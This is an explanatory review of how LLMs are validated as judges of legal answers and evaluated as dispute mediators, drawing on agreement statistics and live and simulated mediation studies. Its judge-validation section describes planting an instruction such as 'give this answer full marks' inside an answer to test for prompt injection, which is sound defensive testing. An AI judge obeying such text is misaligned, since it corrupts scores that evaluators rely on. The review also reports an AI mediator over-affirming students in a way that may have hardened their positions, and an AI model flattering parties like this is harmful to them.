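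The examiners disagreed sharply about three answers to a question on company law. The candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section, which protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. Under the rules, a right conclusion earns 0 or 1 point with "unusable" reasoning and 7 or 8 with "good" reasoning, but the rules don't cover answers that omit the decisive section. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

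Of the 26 models, 22 had an average score in or near the majority's range on these answers. Three fell between that range and the strict examiner's scores, and one, GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to the strict examiner with an average of 2.33. None reproduced the strict reading. The models came from many companies and varied widely in size and price, so a more varied panel would probably not have represented the minority view.

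Overall agreement figures don't show this problem. Across all 15 answers, three leading models agreed far more than the examiners did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 against 0.36. Without the three disputed answers, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. The models therefore appeared more consistent almost entirely because they took one side of a dispute that the examiners had not settled.

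Even "taking one side" overstates how closely the models agreed with the examiners. Five of the nine scores that the three leading models gave the disputed answers were 5.5, which is above the strict examiner's scores but below all of the other two examiners' scores.

One examiner's marks on three similar answers are weak evidence of a minority school of thought, and that examiner may just be unusually strict. The result is still a reason for care in choosing a judge because, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out, choosing the model that best matches the panel as a whole will favour one that follows the majority.

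### Picking a different winner

Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context*, took 50 questions that Bangladeshis had posted in a Facebook group for legal help. Four models answered them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and licensed lawyers scored the answers out of 5:

| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score | Lawyers' score |
|---|---|---|
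| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.61 | 4.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.77 | 3.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.27 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.18 | 3.38 |

The judge and the lawyers agreed on the bottom two models but reversed the top two. The judge scored Gemini 2.0 Flash higher, but by a margin small enough to be chance. The lawyers' preference for GPT-4.1 Mini was significant in a test that compared the two models question by question, but not in a broader test of all four models. The disagreement was most obvious in the clarity scores, where the lawyers put GPT-4.1 Mini well ahead (4.58 against 4.18) and the judge scored it slightly lower (4.50 against 4.65). A judge like this could be used to rule out weak models, but it shouldn't be used to choose between two good ones.

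The judge and its preferred model both came from Google, but the study can't show whether that mattered. Drozdov and colleagues checked whether their own judges favoured models from the same provider. Each judge agreed least with attorneys on answers from its own provider's models, and they concluded that the judges weren't lenient towards those answers. Low agreement doesn't support that conclusion, because the judges' additional mistakes could have been in the answers' favour.

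### Matching the attorneys

The best result for LLM judges in law comes from the same benchmark. Before using a judge, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three models mark 341 rubric items pass or fail across 45 answers. The models agreed with the attorneys' majority at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.64 among the attorneys themselves.

These figures don't show that the models were better than the attorneys. As Nagl notes, they measure the judge's agreement with a majority but the attorneys' agreement with one another. A majority is easier to agree with because it cancels out individual mistakes.

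If each attorney is right about 91% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, two attorneys would agree on about 84% of items (0.91² + 0.09²), close to the 83.4% in the study. The majority of three would be right about 98% of the time, and a fourth, equally accurate attorney would agree with that majority on about 89% of items. The best models agreed with the majority on 87.4%, so they may have been about as good as a typical attorney or slightly worse.

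Comparing each attorney with the majority would be unfair in the other direction, because the attorney's own vote helps to decide it. When three attorneys split on a pass-or-fail item, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three attorneys match the majority. If pairs agree on 83.4% of items, each attorney therefore matches the majority on 91.7% on average, which is more than any of the models. (One passage in the paper describes the 83.4% itself as agreement with the majority, but the notes to its table say that it compares attorneys with each other.)

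The benchmark's main score depends on whole answers, which pass only if they meet every criterion. On whole answers, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority at a kappa of 0.71, slightly below the attorneys' 0.74. Small biases matter more for whole answers than for single criteria. A judge that wrongly failed one in ten criteria at random would pass a perfect answer with nine criteria only 39% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly higher kappa than GPT-5.4, but it wrongly failed items more than three times as often as it wrongly passed them, so Drozdov and colleagues sensibly chose GPT-5.4.

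The benchmark provides good evidence that a recent model can apply narrow criteria written by attorneys to questions with objective answers. It leaves out strategy, client counselling and negotiation, so it provides little evidence of how well a model would judge a mediator's message.

Salinas and colleagues, who study tasks closer to non-verifiable work, report that a separate LLM judge can reliably extend their comparison of professors and models to further models. This would save professors a great deal of time, but a judge that matches their preferences between current answers may misjudge a new model with a different style. Professors should therefore still compare a sample of each new model's answers.

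### Validating a judge

An evaluator should test a judge on the kind of work it will mark. The following procedure builds on safeguards that Nagl proposes.

At least three experts should independently rate the same answers as the judge, without knowing its verdicts, each other's ratings or who wrote the answers. The sample must include some fluent but seriously wrong answers, because a judge that gives everything 85 to 90 points will seem accurate if every answer is good.

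**Run the alternative annotator test.** Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed this test in 2025 to decide whether a model can stand in for human raters. It avoids the unfair comparison above by holding the judge and each expert to the same standard:

1. Set one expert aside.
2. For each answer, check whether the judge or that expert agrees more closely with the remaining experts.
3. Calculate the share of answers on which the judge does at least as well as the expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
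4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the savings from using a model, and the proposers suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts.
5. Repeat this for every expert, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 answers the judge is closer to the other experts 5 times, the expert is closer 10 times and they tie 85 times. The judge is at least as close as the expert on 90% of answers, and the expert is at least as close as the judge on 95%. The judge trails by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.04. This is well within the allowance of 0.2, so the judge succeeds against this expert. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, so evaluators should also publish the result with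 no allowance.

The test is easier to pass when the experts disagree, because the expert who is set aside then also agrees poorly with the others. Nagl reports that on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, a judge passed against three experts whose agreement with each other was only 0.49 (weighted kappa). A judge also does better on the test by siding with the majority, so one that ignored the strict Thai examiner could still pass.

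**Accept every defensible rating.** *Rating indeterminacy* means that more than one rating of the same answer can be right. If the evaluator makes experts choose one anyway, the choice can distort which judge looks best. Suppose 70 of 100 client letters have one right verdict, and the other 30 could reasonably pass or fail, but the experts pass all 30 when they have to choose:

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
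|---|---|---|
| Right on the 70 clear letters | 63 | 70 |
| Passes among the 30 open letters | 30 | 15 |
| Score against one forced verdict | 93% | 85% |
| Score when either defensible verdict counts | 93% | 100% |

The forced verdicts favour Judge X, although only X made real mistakes. Nagl cites a drop in performance of up to 31% for judges chosen in this way. To avoid this, evaluators can ask experts to mark every rating they could defend, then remove any that rest on a legal or factual error. For the disputed Thai answers, the remaining set would contain the strict and generous scores, but not necessarily the 5.5 in between.

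**The final test should use separate tasks.** An evaluator who uses some answers to improve the judge's instructions can't use the same answers to show that the judge works. The evaluator should split the data by task, because even new answers to a question may be easy to judge once the instructions have been adjusted to that question.

**The evaluator should try to fool the judge.** An empty answer or one that only copies the facts should score close to zero, and padding shouldn't raise a score. The evaluator should also hide an instruction such as "give this answer full marks" in an answer. Nagl cites a study of rubric-based judges in which such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average.

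A judge can give the same answer different marks on different runs. The evaluator should have the judge mark a sample of answers several times and report how many verdicts change, counting wrong passes and wrong fails separately. Consistency alone is not enough. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of human raters.

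**The judge needs validating again when the model changes.** Nagl cites research in which updates shifted a judge's severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. On a 100-point exam with a pass mark of 50, a shift that large could turn a failing 45 into a passing 58. The evaluator should record the judge's exact version, keep the human-rated answers private, and have each new version grade them before comparing its scores with old ones.

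## Measuring what happens to the parties in a mediated dispute

Anyone who rates a mediator's message, whether a lawyer or an LLM judge, is an onlooker. In the picture dispute, an onlooker may admire a message that gives A and B equal space, while A may take the equal space as a refusal to admit that B did anything wrong. A clumsier message may work better if it lets B take the picture down without losing face. The experiment on 50 invented disputes had no real parties, so its ratings can't show which message would have led to an agreement or whether that agreement would have been fair.

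### From onlookers' ratings to live disputes

A research group around James Hale and Jonathan Gratch has moved from collecting ratings to measuring outcomes, using the same invented dispute throughout. A buyer orders a basketball jersey, believes the wrong one arrived and demands a refund. The seller replies that the buyer misread the listing, and each posts a bad review of the other. People playing the two roles must settle the refund, the reviews and any apologies.

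*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used recorded versions of this dispute. Online workers with no mediation training read them message by message and intervened where they saw fit, and a language model did the same. Another 106 workers then compared the two interventions blind. They preferred the model's by 71 votes to 35 and rated it more likely to lead to a resolution (7.39 against 6.33 out of 10). These ratings were guesses, since the parties had finished arguing before anyone wrote either message.

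The group then ran 98 live disputes in which an untrained person acted as mediator. The buyer and seller reached agreement in 81% of the disputes where the mediator stepped in and 77% of those where the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could be due to chance. The mediators rated their own contribution more highly than the buyers and sellers did.

The 81% and 77% don't show that the mediators were useless, because only about 17 disputes had a silent mediator and mediators tend to step in when a dispute is going badly. A mediator who helps settle half of the worst disputes can still have a lower success rate than one who stays silent in easy disputes that the parties settle themselves. To avoid this problem, an evaluator has to decide at random which disputes get a mediator.

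Hale and colleagues also asked GPT-4o when it would have intervened. In the half of the disputes where the human's timing was closer to the model's, 11% ended without agreement, compared with 29% in the other half. This difference may not be due to the model's timing, because the measure counts a dispute as a perfect match if neither the human nor the model would have intervened, and calm disputes are more likely both to produce such matches and to settle. A separate measure, which left out disputes with a silent mediator, compared the human's reasons for intervening with the model's. Matching reasons were also associated with fewer failures, but no model had yet spoken to a party.

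### A live test of an AI mediator

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play the seller in a dispute and divided them among an AI mediator, a human mediator and no mediator. The human mediators were online workers, not professionals. GPT-4o always played the buyer, because the researchers wanted an angry buyer in every dispute and many people who play the role stay calm.

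After each message from the buyer or seller, GPT-5 mini rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to both parties. The human mediators worked from nearly the same instructions. Once the parties had exchanged eight messages, either could propose a final deal or walk away.

#### Scoring a deal

Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues according to how much they mattered. The buyer's weights were fixed. A party's score for a deal is:

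score = sum over all issues of (weight of the issue × level achieved)

The level is 1 for the party's best result on an issue and 0 for the worst, with 0.5 for a partial refund. The sellers' average weights, rounded, give a useful example:

| Issue | Buyer's weight | Seller's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 39 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 30 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 16 |
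| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15 |

Suppose the parties agree on a half refund, leave both reviews up and don't apologise. The buyer scores 0.5 × 57 + 14 = 42.5 and the seller scores 0.5 × 39 + 16 = 35.5, for a joint score of 78. If they instead agree to a full refund, the removal of both reviews and mutual apologies, the buyer scores 57 + 16 + 13 = 86 and the seller scores 30 + 15 = 45, for a joint score of 131. Both are better off than under the first agreement. Negotiation researchers call such improvements *joint gains*.

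Hale and Gratch gave both parties zero if either walked away. This matches the experiment's bonus payments, but a real seller who walks away still has the money and can leave the review of the buyer up. On the same scale, that is worth 39 + 16 = 55 points, which is more than the 45 from the deal with the highest joint score. **A mediator can therefore raise the joint score by persuading one party to accept a deal that is worse for them than no deal.**

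#### What changed and what didn't

The main results vary widely in strength. The *p* value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below .05.

| Outcome | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's negative emotion (0 to 1) | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI's messages, with no significant fall in the other groups | Significant (p = .01) |
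| Seller's positive emotion (0 to 1) | Rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI's messages | Difference between groups not significant (p = .11) |
| Disputes without agreement | 47.3% with the AI, 54.2% with no mediator, 58.0% with a human | Not significant (p = .53) |
| Joint score | The AI's advantage over human mediators grew with the room for joint gains | Only marginally significant (p = .056) |
| Seller's score | Same pattern | Significant (p = .04) |
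| Buyer's score | Same pattern | Not significant (p = .16) |

The result on negative emotion is the best supported. Mediators often step in when a party is angriest, and that anger may fade anyway, so comparing emotion before and after would overstate any mediator's effect. To check for this, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark the points in unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in, and found no significant fall in negative emotion there.

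However, GPT-4.1 rated the sellers' emotions from their messages. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.58 for anger, but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. The measure of negative emotion combined all three, so only the anger part has much support. It also covers only the messages immediately before and after each intervention, so it doesn't show how sellers felt once the dispute was over.

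The settlement rate was 7 percentage points higher with the AI mediator than with no mediator, but the 95% interval runs from 11 points lower to 25 points higher. The AI may therefore have made settlement more likely or less likely.

The result on joint scores needs even more caution. The analysis compared the AI only with the untrained human mediators, so it doesn't show that the AI did better than no mediator. Walking away counted as zero, so a higher score could come from more agreements, better agreements or both. The sellers' weights were also unstable. When participants divided the points again after the dispute, the new ranking of issues correlated only 0.58 with the old one.

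Any advantage the AI had may have come from suggesting trades more often. It did so at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, it proposed that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay the shipping, and that both sides post neutral updates to their reviews. In a typical message, a human mediator told the parties that both would have to compromise. Some mediators would object that the AI went too far in proposing terms, since the parties are supposed to find their own solution.

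The most serious limitation is that the buyer was an AI. GPT-4o may accept a sensible proposal from GPT-5 more readily than an angry customer would, and that alone could raise the seller's score. Both kinds of mediator could also see how each party had weighted the issues, which a working mediator has to find out by asking.

### Finding out what a party wants

Mediators often ask such questions in *pre-mediation*, a private conversation with each party before the negotiation. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, compared a system built on GPT-4o with human mediators they describe as professionals. Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI and 18 to a human, for eight to ten minutes.

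The AI was better than the human mediators at working out what the students wanted. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical distance between a prediction and the right answer, was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the humans. The students reported similar benefits from both. On a five-point scale, their average confidence that everyone would get a good outcome rose from 3.27 to 4.07 with the AI and from 3.18 to 3.91 with a human. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in each group.

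The self-reports did not capture an important difference between the AI and the humans. The AI's messages affirmed what the student had said 36.6% of the time, compared with 18.9% for humans. Afterwards, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (up 0.20 on average), while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important (down 0.36). The AI may have made students feel ready for the negotiation while making them less willing to compromise.

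Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and affirm less. With 22 new students, its rate of affirmation fell to 16.8%. The students' confidence in negotiating still rose, but their gain in trust was no longer significant. For the new version, Bergen and Kraus report results only on confidence, trust and readiness to stick to one's principles, so it is unclear whether the students' positions still hardened.

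No negotiation followed in either study. A mediator who understands a party's priorities should be better at suggesting trades, but nobody tested whether the AI's more accurate predictions led to better agreements.

### Replacing the parties with models

Live disputes are slow and expensive to run, so researchers have begun using language models to play the parties too. They can then repeat the same dispute with and without a mediator, which is impossible with real people because they remember the first attempt.

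In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) built 40 scenarios from real public conflicts, five in each of eight fields, including law, healthcare and business. They kept only scenarios in which the parties failed to reach agreement in all three runs without a mediator. They ran each scenario under 15 conditions, such as a third party joining or both parties being quick to anger. Unlike the mediators in the jersey experiment, these AI mediators could not see the parties' private priorities.

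#### Scoring a topic only when it moves

In SoCRATES, an LLM judge tracks how close the parties are to agreement on each topic. It reads the whole conversation once for each topic, finds the messages that discuss it or change a party's position, and scores agreement from 1 to 5 at those points. Each score carries over until the next such message. An earlier method had a judge score every topic after every message, including topics that nobody had mentioned.

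Suppose A and B are discussing two topics, the picture and the insults, with agreement scores of 2 and 3. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, these scores are 0.25 and 0.5, which average 0.375. B now promises to stop the insults, which raises that topic's score to 1. Nobody has mentioned the picture, so its score stays at 0.25 and the average becomes 0.625. A judge who scored both topics again might raise the score for the picture just because the conversation had become friendlier.

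Two experts scored 1,844 short exchanges in the same way. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at .82, compared with .37 for the earlier method. This is good evidence that the judge can follow agreement through a conversation, although a judge that was consistently too generous could get the same correlation. The result also doesn't show that the simulated parties behave like people.

#### Closing a third of the gap

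Yun and colleagues measured each mediator's contribution by its *consensus gain*:

consensus gain = 100 × (agreement with mediator − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without)

If the parties end at 0.40 without a mediator and 0.60 with one, the mediator has closed 0.20 of a gap of 0.60, which is a gain of 33. The best of the eight models, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged a gain of 34.4. A mediator can bring the parties closer on every topic without settling any dispute completely, so this average doesn't mean that the model settled a third of the disputes.

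The average gain across the models was 41.3 for transaction disputes and 19.0 for legal disputes. The jersey dispute is a transaction dispute, the easier type, so success there may not carry over to legal mediation. Results within the legal field ranged from −1.2 to 41.2, but they come from only five scenarios, too few to rank models for legal work. The OpenAI and Google models tested were also small, cheap versions, so stronger models may do better.

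Quick intervention was a poor predictor of success. Qwen3-30B was one of the two quickest models to respond when agreement fell, and an observer might well have praised its timing, but it had the lowest consensus gain, 15.7.

#### Are simulated parties realistic?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to check this against real cases in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*. They started with 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. The court had left out the mediation conversations for privacy, so legal experts reconstructed how the mediation might have gone in 20 of the disputes. Experts then compared these reconstructions with simulations of the same disputes on 18 aspects, such as whether the mediator kept order and whether the solution was lawful.

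Most comparisons were ties. The paper concludes that the simulations were indistinguishable from real mediations in most respects, but the experts never saw a real mediation. The results show that lawyers find a model's version of a mediation about as convincing as another lawyer's version.

Some of the simulation's apparent strengths may be faults. Experts preferred the simulated parties for effective communication in 50% of disputes and the reconstructed ones in 5%. For avoiding offensive language, they preferred the simulated parties in 30% and the reconstructed ones in 5%. Real people in a dispute interrupt, insult each other and miss the point, so simulated parties who are clearer and more polite may make the mediator's job too easy.

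Simulations are still useful for finding weaknesses with little effort. A mediator that worsens a dispute between polite simulated parties probably isn't ready for real ones. A good result in simulation justifies a live test but should not replace it.

### What counts as a good outcome

In simulations by Chen and colleagues, when every party was told to put the others' interests first, the share of disputes that settled rose from 82% to 97%, but the parties' satisfaction fell slightly, from 54.8 to 53.4 out of 100. The researchers call this "surface-level consensus". The parties were models, so the results are limited evidence about people, but the same thing could easily happen in a real mediation where one side gives in to end the argument.

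A **settlement rate** counts every agreement as a success. If a landlord owes a tenant a $2,000 deposit and a mediator persuades the tenant to accept $500, the dispute counts as settled even though the tenant has given up $1,500. An evaluator could compare each settlement with an independent lawyer's estimate of what each party would probably have received without settling, after costs and delay. It is reasonable for a party to accept less to avoid a trial, but a service has a problem if its settlements regularly fall far below the estimate for one type of party.

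Matching past settlements has the same weakness. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *AI Can Now Resolve Commercial Disputes* (2025) describes a test in which a model read the papers from 12 old disputes and proposed figures within 10% of the actual settlement every time. That accuracy is impressive as prediction, though less so if the author refined the prompts on the same 12 disputes. It doesn't show that the settlements were fair, or that the parties would have accepted those figures before months of negotiation.

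**Satisfaction** can depend on what a party doesn't know. The tenant may be delighted with $500 if nobody explained that the whole deposit was due. In the picture dispute, A may be content with B's promise to stop the insults, unaware that the law may entitle A to have the picture deleted. Evaluators can ask about satisfaction again after an independent adviser explains the party's rights. A sharp drop means the first answer was a poor measure of the outcome.

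Observers can't easily judge how satisfied the parties are. When three legal experts rated satisfaction from the simulated conversations, their agreement was only 0.344, so evaluators have to ask the parties themselves.

Perceived fairness is worth a separate question, because a party can get poor terms and still feel that the mediator listened. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, review research on how people see AI in courts and mediation. People tend to value AI for accuracy and consistency, and humans for empathy and the chance to tell their side. But much of this research is older than today's models, and many studies gave participants only a vague description of the AI, so people who have just used an AI mediator may answer differently.

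In litigation, a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad. To account for this, an evaluator can randomly assign many similar cases to lawyers with and without an AI tool, which should spread the bad facts evenly between the two groups. A difference in results would then be some evidence of the tool's effect, but very little evidence of the quality of any single brief.

No single measure is enough for mediation, and a combined score would let a high settlement rate hide unfair terms. It is better to publish a few results side by side:

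| Measure | What to publish with it |
|---|---|
| Settlement rate | How the terms compare with each party's likely result without a settlement |
| Joint score | Each party's own score, and the value to each of walking away |
| Satisfaction | The answer before and after independent advice |
| Calmer messages | Whether each party felt able to raise what mattered to them |
| Time to settlement | Whether both parties had kept the agreement six months later |

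### Deployed tools and trained mediators

No known published data cover what happens to the parties when a deployed AI system mediates their dispute, and no known live trial compares an AI mediator's results with those of trained mediators. Bergen and Kraus come closest, but the students in their study never negotiated. Hale and Gratch acknowledge that professional use would require a comparison with trained mediators.

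Arbitration also lacks outcome data, although an AI tool has been deployed. Unlike a mediator, an arbitrator decides the dispute. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews its decisions. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026), the tool had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it.

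According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the association says the tool can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. Speed matters to a builder waiting for payment, but it doesn't show whether the awards are right or whether the losing side accepts them.

Parties also consult chatbots themselves, and this is already affecting settlements. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys complain that it gives clients unrealistic expectations and makes cases harder to settle. These are anecdotes from attorneys whose clients use chatbots to question their advice, and some of those clients may have been right to hold out. Evaluators should still ask whether parties used a chatbot, since a mediator may now be competing with its advice.

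A mediation service could produce the missing evidence by asking parties whether they would accept either an AI or a trained human as mediator, then randomly assigning those who agree to one or the other. The service would have to keep parties who drop out in the results, because otherwise a mediator who drives difficult people away would appear more successful. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the settlement rate from 50% to 60%, the service would need about 515 disputes in each group. A busy small-claims programme could reach that number, but it would need many more disputes to detect a rare harm, such as a mediator pressing a frightened party to settle.
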